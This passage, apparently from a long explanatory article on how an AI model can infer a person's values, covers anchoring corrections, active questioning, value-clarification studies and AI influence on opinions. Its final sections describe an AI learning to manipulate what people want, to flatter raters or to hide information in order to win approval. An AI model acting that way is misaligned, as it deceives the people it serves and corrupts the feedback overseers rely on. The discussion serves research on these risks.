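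The third option is to ask her to forecast the figure she would reach after an evening's thought, this time as an 80% range, and score the range against the figure she does reach. The assistant should not show her the range again before she answers. Even then, her answer depends on what she thought about and what information she had. She may also stay close to her first answer because she remembers it, which would make her ranges look better than they are.

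Of these substitutes, reflection is the best basis for correcting ranges about her lasting priorities, though it takes the most effort. Suppose the assistant collects 20 such pairs over a year, on questions about queues, weekend work and evenings with her daughter, and 12 of her figures fall inside her 80% ranges. Her hit rate is 60%, so the assistant would widen later ranges of this kind by a factor of 1.28/0.84, or about 1.5. With only 20 pairs, this factor is rough. The corrected range predicts what she will conclude after an evening's thought. For the eight misses, the assistant can also ask what she thought of in the evening that she hadn't considered that afternoon. If she often mentions her daughter, it should bring up family time before it next asks her for a range.

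## Updating on the answer and choosing the next question

After Ana answers, the assistant has to revise its estimate of her values and decide whether to ask another question. It uses its response model for both. The model normally treats differences between her answers and her values as random noise with no consistent bias, but when the assistant knows that something distorted an answer, it can include that distortion in the model.

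### Correcting an answer for a known bias

Suppose the assistant mentioned a $60 courier just before asking Ana whether she would pay $25 to save an hour. Its earlier tests suggest that such figures pull her valuation 30% of the way towards them. It should then expect her to answer as if the hour were worth

shifted value = v + 0.3 × (60 − v)

If the hour is worth $40 to her, she answers as if it were worth $46, and the chance of a yes is 89%. If it is worth $10, she answers as if it were worth $25, and the chance of a yes is 50%. Starting from even odds, a yes gives

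P($40 | yes) = (0.5 × 0.89) / (0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.50) = 0.64

Without the correction, the assistant would have put this probability at 82%. The yes is weaker evidence because Ana would now say yes half the time even if her hour were worth only $10. A no still lowers the probability to 18%, because she would be saying it despite the pull toward yes.

The correction can change what the assistant does. After a yes, the correction lowers the assistant's average estimate of what the hour is worth from $34.53 to $29.21, so it would no longer hire a courier for $30.

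But it can't recover the information lost to the $60 figure. The pull narrows the gap between the two hypotheses from $30 to $21, and the question yields about 0.14 bits on average instead of 0.31. Asking about $35.50, halfway between the shifted values, would raise this only to 0.17.

The assistant also doesn't know the pull exactly. After a yes, the probability of the $40 hypothesis would be 76% if the pull were 10%, and 56% if it were 50%. An assistant that considers pulls of 10%, 30% and 50% equally likely still ends up at 64% after one yes. The uncertainty matters more over a series of answers, because the same unknown pull affects all of them and the assistant can't treat their errors as independent. The assistant also measured the pull on prices Ana named, and the pull on her yes-or-no answers may be different.

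A cruder approach is to give suspect answers less weight. Horter and colleagues had a language model estimate D, the probability that a bias influenced a person's choice, and then set the consistency parameter for that choice to

b = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

θ is the level of suspicion at which the weight has fallen by half, and k controls how sharply it falls. A lower weight reduces the answer's effect but doesn't change its direction. The researchers estimated D from both the situation and the option the person chose, so an answer that goes against the bias keeps its weight, as Ana's "no" does.

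Horter and colleagues tested this on questions that have correct answers, such as probability puzzles, with simulated annotators who usually preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The trained model chose unbiased answers more often than one trained with a fixed b. But they used the correct answers to choose k and θ, and Ana's assistant has no correct answers to use.

### Why more questions do not remove a bias

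Ordinary noise pushes some answers up and others down, so it shrinks as the assistant averages more of them. A constant bias pushes every answer the same way. For the average of n answers, the expected squared error is

error² = bias² + σ² / n

where σ is the standard deviation of a single answer. Suppose an hour is worth $25 to Ana, the prices she names vary with a standard deviation of $10, and the assistant mentions $60 every time. Her answers will average $35.50, which is $10.50 too high. The typical error is $14.50 with one answer, $11.60 with four and $10.55 with a hundred. By then, an assistant that allows only for noise would be 95% sure that the hour is worth between $33.50 and $37.50.

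In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found errors of this kind in two datasets of human feedback, where people's inconsistency leaned in particular directions. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

An AI that treats a person's systematic bias as random noise can end up with less accurate beliefs about their goals than it started with. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found this by simulating people who were short-sighted, too optimistic or irrational in some other way, and having a robot infer their goals from their actions. The study used simulations because nobody has independent access to what real people want. The robot did better when it assumed the right type of bias than when it assumed noise, even if it got the size of the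 bias somewhat wrong.

A bias can even help the robot learn a person's preferences, if the robot models the bias correctly. In one of their driving examples, a far-sighted driver behaves the same way whether or not she likes speed, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake too early and so reveals her preference.

How accurate the model of the person needs to be depends on the kind of error. Hong and Bhatia (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that tiny biases in the model can produce enormous errors in the inferred goals if someone designs them to. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the inferred goals grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so an approximate figure for Ana's pull is probably worth using.

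### What behaviour alone cannot settle

The correction assumes that the pull of the $60 figure is a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of behaviour can establish this. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into actions, which are all an observer sees.

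Any reward function can fit any behaviour, given the right assumptions about how the person turns preferences into choices. Suppose Ana accepts higher prices after hearing about a $60 courier. She may want to save money but be prone to anchoring. She may be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what she does. Or she may want the opposite of everything she does and always choose what she wants least. All three explanations predict the same answers, and watching her in more situations won't separate them, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

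Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation has to contain enough information to generate Ana's behaviour, and the absurd ones contain little else. Reversing both the wants and the planner in an explanation adds only a few instructions to the program, so simplicity can't distinguish what Ana wants from its exact opposite.

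The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects her. This last step is a conjecture supported by an informal argument, but the mirror-image result doesn't depend on it.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI can't work out people's values from observation alone. It also needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people value or what counts as a mistake. Relying on people's own views about bias, as Armstrong proposes, requires one such assumption. If Ana says that the $60 figure shouldn't count, her statement is one more piece of behaviour, and the assistant still has to assume that she is right. That assumption isn't always safe. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

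### What random wording can identify

The assistant can vary its wording at random to learn how each version affects Ana's answers, as it did with the starting prices of $10 and $60. If her answers follow the pull formula, the averages of $22 and $37 also imply that the undistorted value of an hour is $27.14.

This value depends heavily on whether the formula is right. For the unpleasant sound in Ariely and colleagues' experiment, the same calculation gives an undistorted price of about 70 cents, but people who saw no figure asked for only 44 cents. People who saw a figure of 50 cents asked for 60, which a pull from 44 towards 50 can't explain. Chance may account for part of the mismatch, but the assistant should still sometimes ask Ana without mentioning a figure.

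Even then, the assistant has to assume that her answer without a figure is the right one. Some features of a question have no neutral version, because one option must come first and a description must mention either lives saved or lives lost. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which measures the preferences of language models, presents the options in both orders and pools the answers. Pooling assumes that order shouldn't matter and that the two orders distort the answer by similar amounts. These assumptions are reasonable for left and right on a screen, but less so when one version reminds Ana of something she cares about.

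The same difficulty arises when answers change over time. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of the kidney experiment and analysed the choices of 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Many participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. If they did so because they were tired, an AI should give more weight to their earlier answers, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, it should follow the later ones. The choices fit both explanations, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

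### Changing the question to suit the model

A developer could encourage Ana to answer in the way its model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit her. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple delivery game. They taught participants how the game awards points, then showed them pairs of short paths and asked which was better. Because participants had learned the scoring, the researchers could compare what an algorithm learned from their choices with the game's actual scoring.

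The algorithm could use either of two response models, one assuming that people prefer the path that earns more points and the other that they prefer the path with lower regret, meaning the one whose moves come closer to the best possible play. The models can predict different preferences, for instance when a vehicle collects a coin by driving away from its destination.

The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards one model or the other:

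- They displayed each path's points or regret next to it, with about 40 people per group. Answers moved significantly towards whichever model the display matched.
- They trained people to calculate one of the two quantities, with 10 people per group. This also worked for both models, but when people then moved to a different game, only the training about points still had a significant effect.
- They changed only the question, with 9 people per group. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The effects were small, and only the first new wording had a significant one.

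In a version of the game that included chance events, a question intended to move people towards a third model moved them significantly towards regret instead. Developers therefore can't assume that a new wording will have the effect they intend.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that they changed only how people expressed their values, not the values themselves. This is a fair description when the original question is vague. If the assistant asks Ana which of two couriers was better, she might judge how the deliveries turned out or how sensible each choice was at the time. The assistant can measure her view better by specifying which one it means.

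An assistant that taught Ana to consider only price and time because the model includes nothing else would be steering her. If she also cares how couriers treat their drivers, her answers would fit the model better, but the assistant would learn less about her.

A better fit is therefore poor evidence of better measurement, as one of the experiments shows. People trained to add up points gave answers that matched the points model more closely, but an algorithm that learned from those answers played the game comparatively badly. The researchers attribute this to the scoring being hard to work out from that kind of answer. Ana has no known scoring to compare with, so the assistant could check whether a model built from her guided answers predicts choices she makes without guidance and later stands by.

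Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest asking both kinds of question, about outcomes and about decisions. Someone may think that winning a lottery is better than losing it but that buying the ticket was a bad decision, so asking her only one kind of question would miss part of what she thinks.

### Choosing the most informative question

Active learning means choosing each question by how much its answer should teach. The usual measure is expected information gain:

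gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | values)

H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is the assistant's uncertainty about what Ana will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the assistant knew her values, because her answers aren't perfectly consistent.

For the original $25 question, with no mention of $60, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0.69, so the gain is 0.31 bits, as before. If the assistant asked about $60 instead, it could be fairly sure the person would say no. The first term would fall to 0.34 bits, the second to 0.29, and the gain to 0.05.

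The first term favours questions whose answers the assistant can't predict. At the start, these can still be easy for Ana, because $25 is far from both $10 and $40. As the assistant learns, the range of plausible values narrows, and the price that best separates them approaches her true value. If only $20 and $30 remain, the best price to ask about is still $25, but the choice is now close for her whichever value is right.

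People answer least consistently when the options are close, as the kidney experiments found. *Moral Change or Noise?* also reports less stable answers from people who used more features and, to a smaller extent, from people who took longer to decide. *DAPPER* (2025) tested people by having them compare pairs of robot behaviours, given a known target. When the behaviours were very similar, people judged about 60% of the pairs indistinguishable. When they expressed a preference, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity, and always right once the behaviours differed enough.

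Late questions may not feel harder, though. In *Beyond Labels* (2026), researchers expected information gain to select easy questions first and borderline cases later. They compared response times for the first five questions with those from around the 200th and 1,000th rounds, and found no difference after adjusting for question length. But they used the stage of learning as a stand-in for difficulty, and response time doesn't show how consistent the answers were.

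The second term of the formula subtracts the noise the assistant expects, which should keep it from asking about close calls, but only if it has the right b. With b at 0.1, asking about $25 to separate $20 from $30 gains only 0.04 bits. An assistant that wrongly assumed a b of 0.3 would expect 0.31 bits, about seven times as much. It would ask too many of these questions, and after a yes it would be 82% sure of $30 when the answer justified only 62%.

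### Active questions against random ones

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compared two active learning methods with asking random questions. Every answer came from a simulated agent that chose between pairs of cases, such as two kidney patients described by several features.

The first active method divides the comparisons into two groups by the agent's predicted answer, then selects the comparison closest to the boundary between them. The second, a Bayesian method, keeps a probability distribution over possible preferences and selects the comparison with the highest expected information gain.

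In most simulations, an agent gave each feature a random weight between −1 and 1 and chose the case with the higher total. The researchers varied the number of features from 3 to 15 and asked up to 50 questions. They measured how often the learned model agreed with the agent on 1,000 new comparisons and averaged the results over 50 agents.

To test changing preferences, they had agents switch to new weights after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some agents began to use only one feature, some went from one feature to all of them, and others adopted an entirely new set of weights. To test models that didn't match how agents made decisions, they fitted simple weighted sums to agents that used if-then rules, combined features in ways a sum can't express, or relied on information the learner didn't have. They also tested two kinds of noise. Some agents had fixed weights but made random errors when comparing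 totals, while others had weights that varied from question to question.

| What the simulation changed | Bayesian method compared with random questions | Boundary method compared with random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences change, 5 features | Often better, sometimes within 10 questions of the change | Slower to recover |
| Preferences change after 20 or 30 questions, 10 features | Often similar or worse | Often similar or worse |
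| Agent uses if-then rules | Slightly better after 30 questions with many features, similar or worse with few | Similar or worse with few features |
| Agent combines a few features | Better after 30 questions | Better after 30 questions |
| Many features hidden from the learner | Little advantage | Little advantage |
| Errors in comparing totals | Better, even with large errors | Better with small errors, similar with large ones |
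| Weights vary between questions | Similar in most cases | Similar in most cases |

Both active methods were ahead before preferences changed. Afterwards, their earlier questions put them at a disadvantage, because they had chosen those questions to identify preferences the agent no longer had. With ten features and a late change, neither method regained its lead within the 50 questions. This matters because active learning is meant to require few questions.

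The results are fairly encouraging for Ana's trade-off between money and time, which involves only two features, but less so for an AI that has to learn how someone weighs a dozen moral considerations. It would help to know which kind of noise real people have, because the Bayesian method coped well with errors in comparing totals but gained little when the weights varied. Both kinds would make people waver on close calls. To tell them apart, an AI could compare answers about pairs of options that are equally close overall but differ on one feature or on many. If the weights vary, answers should be less stable for the pairs that differ on many features.

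The simulated agents also showed no framing or anchoring effects, and each changed its preferences at most once. The simulations therefore show how active learning can fail, but not how often it would fail with people. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent answers more weight when preferences are likely to change, and using models that allow features to interact. Both remedies require the developer to know in advance which kind of problem to expect.

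### Asking easier questions

Earlier work in robotics tried to make active questions easier to answer. In the late 2010s, robots that learned from comparisons often chose the question likely to eliminate the most hypotheses, a method called volume removal. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that might ask whether someone would rather have it reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The paper proves that asking a person to choose between two identical options is a perfect question by the standard of volume removal, because the robot can't predict which one she will choose.

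Expected information gain gives identical options the lowest possible score, because the answer would be random whatever the person values. To compare the two methods, Bıyık and colleagues had 15 people judge simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 people judge the movements of a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, without knowing which was which. Participants found the questions based on information gain easier in every task. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions.

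The researchers also let simulated people answer "about equal", which reduced wrong answers. With their setting, the model gives this reply a 46% probability when the options are exactly tied, and a lower one as they grow further apart. The reply is also useful evidence. If Ana says that paying $25 and doing the errand are about equal, the assistant learns that an hour is probably worth close to $25 to her, which a forced yes or no would have hidden.

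Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* that options can also be too different. They model answers as becoming unreliable both when two options are nearly identical and when they have too little in common to compare. Their method creates two options on either side of its best estimate of what the person wants, keeps them a moderate distance apart, and makes them differ most in the respect where that estimate is least certain. The evidence that options can be too different is weaker than the evidence that they can be too similar. In the *DAPPER* test, accuracy kept improving as the behaviours grew more different, but those behaviours differed on a single known feature, so having too little in common was not an issue.

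### Random questions, repeats and rival models

Easier questions don't help if the assistant is choosing them with a mistaken model. It can check the model by asking Ana some questions at random. These show how well the model predicts her answers in general, while questions chosen for being hard to predict would understate its accuracy. Random questions also cover areas that the assistant thinks it has settled. Keswani and colleagues compared entirely active with entirely random questioning, so their results don't show what mixture would work best.

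The assistant can estimate b by repeating questions. If an hour is worth $40 to Ana and b is 0.1, she should give the same answer to the $25 question on two occasions only about 70% of the time. If she does so 95% of the time, b is closer to 0.24, and the assistant can learn more from each answer. It should leave a few days between repeats so that she is less likely to answer from memory.

The assistant should also expect its model to work better for some people than for others. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, models each trained on one person's choices made errors about 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable. For the least stable group, errors also tended to increase with the number of questions since training. Occasionally repeating questions would show when an old model needs replacing.

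Repeating the question in the same words can't reveal a constant bias, so the assistant should also consider several response models. Suppose it thinks the $60 figure is equally likely to have pulled Ana's answer by 30% or to have had no effect. If it averages over the two possibilities, a yes to $25 gives the $40 hypothesis a probability of 71%. The probability that the $60 figure had an effect also rises, from 50% to 58%, because a pull makes a yes more likely. Later questions with different figures, or none, would help the assistant tell the two models apart.

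Keeping probabilities also prevents a single biased answer from ruling out a person's true preferences. *Preference Construction* (2025) points out that this can happen with some elicitation procedures. If the assistant treated a yes to $25 as proof that Ana's hour is worth at least that much, it could never reach the right figure if that were $20. A Bayesian update makes $20 less likely but leaves it possible. This protects against occasional mistaken answers, but a bias that affects every answer will still mislead the assistant unless one of its models includes that bias.

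### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues gave their robot a stopping rule. The robot subtracts a penalty for asking each question from the question's expected information gain, and stops when no question leaves a positive result. They proved that this rule is optimal when the goal is information for its own sake, because later questions can't be expected to yield more information than the best question available now.

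But Ana's assistant needs information to make decisions, so it should use the value-of-information rule instead and stop once another answer is unlikely to change its actions enough to justify asking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) includes permission in this calculation, because an answer can also change what an agent is allowed to do.

The rule can stop too early if the assistant looks only one question ahead, as Dong and colleagues do to keep the calculation manageable. When a courier charges $12, one answer to the $25 question can't change the decision to hire the courier. But if Ana says no on two separate days, the assistant's estimate falls to $11.42, and it would no longer hire the courier. The chance of changing the decision this way is worth about 20 cents for a single errand, which may not cover the time Ana spends answering. If the assistant expects fifty such errands over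 the next year, that chance is worth about $10, so it should ask.

An assistant with a mistaken response model can also stop asking questions too soon, because if it ignores a constant bias, it will become certain of the wrong figure. It should therefore apply the rule under every response model it still finds plausible. After her yes following the $60 figure, it values the hour at $34.53 if the figure had no effect and at $29.21 if the figure pulled her answer. Both values are well above $20, so it can hire a courier at that price without knowing which model is right. If the courier costs $30, the two models lead to different decisions, so the assistant should ask her again on another day without mentioning $60.

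## Checking the result with the person and limiting the AI's influence

Before Ana's assistant starts spending her money without asking, it should tell her what it has concluded and let her correct it. It might write that she would usually pay up to $25 to save an hour, and more if the errand would cut into an evening with her daughter. It could add that it would have hired a $22 courier last Tuesday and turned down a $30 one on Saturday morning. The examples matter because, as Li and colleagues found, people often notice what is wrong with a general statement only when they see its consequences. The assistant should also point out answers that conflict, such as a choice to pay $30 for an hour she valued at $20, and let her change one, both or neither.

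A mismatch can have several causes, each with a different remedy. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (2023) gives the example of Amber, who takes part in an online consultation about COVID-19 rules. Her software agent detects that the values it has inferred for her are far from the group's. The agent's list of values may leave out what she cares about, the agent may have misread what she did, or she may dispute that she differs from the group. The agent asks her why she voted for a particular proposal and shows her which values it found in her arguments. Nobody has tested this design, and an agent that questions people only when they differ from the majority pressures them to conform. Ana's assistant should look for conflicts among her own answers instead.

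### Editing an inferred profile

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas tested this kind of correction on 899 people in *From Weights to Words* (July 2026). They wanted to address the problem that two options usually differ in many ways at once. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably prefers small classes, but Brown also comes earlier in the alphabet, and nothing in a standard statistical model rules that out as the reason.

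Their method has a language model write reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condense them into a short list of named dimensions. For films, the ten dimensions included emotional depth, action and humour. The language model then scores each option on every dimension. The program uses a person's choices to estimate how much weight she gives each dimension, with the same curve as in the formula for Ana's answers. Because the dimensions have names, the program can report its conclusions in ordinary language.

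Each participant made 20 choices, either between two actions in a moral dilemma (450 people) or between two films (449 people). A third of the participants only made choices. After each choice, the others also saw three statements about what that choice seemed to reveal. Some could keep or remove each statement, while others could change its strength on a five-step scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love". The program combined these edits with the choices, and the researchers measured how well it predicted each choice from the rest of that person's data.

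| Comparison | Change in accuracy, moral dilemmas | Change in accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Keeping or removing statements, compared with choices alone | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Changing a statement's strength, compared with choices alone | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The edits helped most when the program had seen only a few choices. In every comparison, people preferred the profile that included their edits, even in the film group whose edits had not improved the predictions. Those edits may have failed to help partly because the question asked which film people would rather watch right now. Someone could correctly confirm that she loves serious drama and still pick a comedy that evening.

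The accuracy gains depended on how heavily the program weighted the edits. The live version had given them too much weight, so Wojtowicz and colleagues chose the weights after the experiment and checked them on participants whose data they had not used to set them. A developer would need a small trial to find the right weight for each new topic.

Participants also made all their choices in one short session, with the statements appearing in between. Someone who has just confirmed that she values privacy might choose the more private option next time to be consistent, which would make her edits look more accurate than they were. The group that adjusted the strength of statements also started from a level the program had selected, which can anchor people's answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether edits predict what people will choose a month later.

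### What medicine has learned

Researchers in medicine have tested many more exercises of this kind. *Clarifying values*, a 2013 review, defined them as methods that help patients think about how desirable the options or their features are in a particular decision. It found no single best way to design them.

Its 2021 successor, *Clarifying Values*, covers randomised trials of 43 methods from 33 articles. Compared with no exercise or a less explicit one, the methods reduced the share of patients whose choice conflicted with their values by 4 percentage points (plausible range 2 to 6). Patients also felt slightly less torn about the decision, by a fifth of a standard deviation.

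Multicriteria decision analysis, which scores each option by the patient's own weights, produced more choices that matched patients' values than the other methods did. Part of this advantage may be circular, because a tool that shows a patient which option fits the weights she has just given is likely to do well if the study judges the match by those same weights.

Patients can also benefit without noticing. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, studied an exercise that asks people to compare packages of features and adapts later comparisons to earlier answers. Patients' choices fitted their values better, but they did not feel clearer about those values or less conflicted. In the film experiment, people felt that one profile represented them better, although its predictions were no more accurate.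 An AI developer who tracks only satisfaction with the process would misjudge both results.

### Interviews and games that help people form values

These medical exercises start from a decision with known options. Other researchers have used conversation to help people put a value into words. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) present Moral Graph Elicitation, a process they designed to decide how a chatbot should handle divisive questions. They tried it with 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation.

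Participants picked one of three questions, such as what a chatbot should tell a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed them. If someone replied with a slogan, it could ask what good the slogan was meant to protect, when they had acted on it, or whom they admired for living that way. It kept asking what they paid attention to when making such choices. From their replies it wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. 97% of participants got a card, and they could ask GPT-4 to change it.

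Participants next read stories, written by GPT-4, about a fictional person who moves from one participant's value to another's. They then answered yes, no or not sure when asked whether that person had become wiser. Their votes produced a "moral graph" that shows which values people considered wiser in which situations. The whole process took a median of 15 minutes.

Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value's position in the graph was fair. Participants also tended to report leaving with a clearer idea of what mattered to them.

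One interview, published in full, shows how someone can approve a card that omits part of her view. A woman who had called abortion murder received a card titled "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it only for Christians, because encouraging people to follow other faiths would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card concerned her personal values and asked again. She refused. When it asked once more, she agreed, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value. No revised card appears in the transcript.

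Klingefjord and colleagues filter out slogans and rules because they define a value as something a person attends to as part of living well. This makes it easier for people with different politics to agree, but it also means that the interviewer's theory determines which parts of an answer count.

In *An Anthropologist LLM to Elicit Users' Moral Preferences Through Role-Play*, De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025) used a game instead of an interview. Ten people played characters facing dilemmas about digital privacy, such as whether to give their details to a "ministry" offering a prize draw. They kept diaries of their reasons and feelings, then compared the game with their own lives in a group discussion. GPT-4o turned this material and the researchers' notes into a profile of each player. A few days later, the players answered ten new yes-or-no questions, and the researchers tested whether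 the model could predict their answers.

The model correctly predicted 80% of the answers when it had the full material and instructions to read it as an anthropologist would, and 70% without those instructions. When the researchers reduced each player's game to a list of yes-or-no choices, accuracy fell to 63% with the instructions and 41% without them.

Beating 41% shows little, since a coin toss would get 50%. The gap between 80% and 70% is also only one question in ten, averaged over ten people from similar cultural backgrounds. De Ninno and colleagues did not compare the profiles with a simple guess based on how most people answer, which might have done well on questions such as whether to scan an unknown QR code for a discount. Still, the results suggest that the reasons people give for a choice carry information that the choice alone does not.

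The game also changed some of the people it was measuring. One player had always used the university's public Wi-Fi without concern but learned about the risks while playing. An accurate prediction of that player's later answers would partly reflect what the game had taught them.

### Does feeling represented show that the AI was right?

A high approval rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because people often accept inexact wording. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers asked 1,501 UK adults for their views on political issues, then gave them AI-written paragraphs to edit until the text reflected their opinion. People changed the paragraphs only 23% of the time, and most changes were minor. Many of the paragraphs may have been accurate, but people may also have kept wording that only roughly matched their views.

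Asking people to choose between two descriptions of their values tests an AI's description more strictly than asking them to approve it. In *AI and My Values* (2026), people saw a chart of their values that a language model had inferred from casual conversations and another based on a standard survey, without knowing which was which. They chose the survey's chart 75% of the time. One of the model's errors was to assume that people didn't care about things they hadn't mentioned. It gave one participant 2 out of 6 for caring about the country's security, while the participant's own answer was 5. The survey had an advantage because people had filled it in themselves, but the result shows that an AI's profile can seem reasonable until people compare it with another one.

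The assistant should therefore treat Ana's approval like any other answer and use a response model for it. Suppose it is 70% sure that a statement about her is right, and that she approves 95% of right statements and 60% of wrong ones. Then

P(right | approves) = (0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60) = 0.79

If she let through only 10% of the wrong statements, her approval would raise the probability that a statement is correct to 96%. Her objections are much more informative than her approval. Even if she lets through most wrong statements, an objection lowers that probability from 70% to 23%.

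To estimate how many errors a person misses, the assistant could add a wrong statement to the list she is checking and tell her beforehand that it has done so, though none of these studies tried this. She would probably read more carefully than usual, so the test would underestimate how many errors she normally misses.

### When help becomes influence

A summary of Ana's values, like every question leading up to it, gives her something to agree with. If people partly construct their preferences while answering, an assistant that helps her reach a view also influences what that view is.

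Experiments with writing assistants show that an AI can shift people's opinions. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes a study in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those whose assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two further experiments in which the attitudes of 2,582 people also moved towards the AI's position. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

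*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how an AI's influence works. It analysed 1,291 writing sessions and found that people using an opinionated assistant shifted from drawing ideas from memory to judging and extending the assistant's ideas. This fits query theory, since the assistant's ideas come up first.

These assistants took a side, but Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested chatbots whose instructions named no values and told them not to recommend anything. They asked 200 US adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where the person's partner doesn't want to live. Before writing their advice on the second of three dilemmas, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that set out the considerations. After each dilemma,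 everyone rated on a six-point scale how much they resembled people with various values.

Compared with people who had read the text, those who had talked to a chatbot shifted 0.31 to 0.43 points towards personal over social values, mostly by giving more weight to values such as achievement and power. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI. People's ratings of their chatbot did not predict how far they had shifted, so asking Ana whether she trusts her assistant wouldn't reveal its effect on her.

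The conversations took about four minutes longer than reading the text, and some of the shift may come from the extra time. Rahman and colleagues also had no group that discussed the dilemma with another person, so their experiment can't show whether talking to an AI affects people differently from talking to a person. Whatever caused the shift, if Ana's assistant asks about her priorities straight after a conversation, her answer may reflect the conversation's influence.

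Some shifts last longer. In an experiment described by Rahman and colleagues, a five-minute chat with a chatbot told to change people's moral judgements still affected those judgements two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), which studied the same kind of chat, found that people's views on how severely to punish wrongdoers also changed slightly, but this was no longer detectable after two weeks.

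The extreme cases are easy to classify. The player who learned about public Wi-Fi gained a relevant fact and could explain why it mattered. Rahman's participants cared more about achievement for a few minutes, but they had learned nothing that would justify the change. The stories in Moral Graph Elicitation are harder to judge. They give people a reason to think one value is wiser than another, but the AI wrote them to make moving from one value to the other seem like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far a convincing story could sway participants in either direction.

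### Why an AI may gain by changing what people want

The influence discussed so far was either a side effect or arranged by a researcher. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains how training could reward an AI for influencing people. The standard assistance game assumes a person's preferences are fixed, but real preferences change, and an AI's actions can help change them.

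In one of their examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He doesn't want to see them and would score the first at −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, showing him the theories gives an equal total after two steps and a higher one from the third onwards. An AI trained to maximise the total of Bob's satisfaction at each moment would therefore learn to convert him, though he would have objected at the start. It can learn this without any intention to manipulate him.

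The same could happen with Ana. Suppose an hour is worth $25 to her and every courier costs $30, so hiring one leaves her $5 worse off. While it arranges the first courier, the assistant talks up how precious her free time is, and she comes to value an hour at $45. Each later courier now leaves her $15 better off by her new standard. Over ten errands, the assistant's score is

−5 + 9 × 15 = $130

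By her original standard, she has lost $50. An assistant that hired nobody would have scored zero.

Ana's original standard isn't automatically the right one either. Perhaps she had been undervaluing her time for years and is glad that someone pointed it out. Carroll and colleagues show that we can't tell from the numbers alone, because the same figures can describe manipulation or welcome advice.

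Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which version of a person an AI should serve, and find a flaw in each. If the assistant always used Ana's first figure, it would hold her to $25 even after she had good reason to change her mind. Making an AI plan only one step ahead removes some incentives to influence people but leaves others, such as showing clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and loses trust later. They also consider letting an AI act only in ways that every version of the person would find at least as good as the AI doing nothing. This is safe, but often no action qualifies. For Ana, it would rule out the $30 courier but allow one at $20, which both versions of her would accept.

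Checking a summary with Ana can create the same incentive. If a developer rewards the assistant whenever she approves its summary, the assistant may learn to write vague or flattering summaries. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about RLHF, where raters judge replies after reading them and a model can gain by flattering the raters or hiding information.

### Safeguards and how well they are tested

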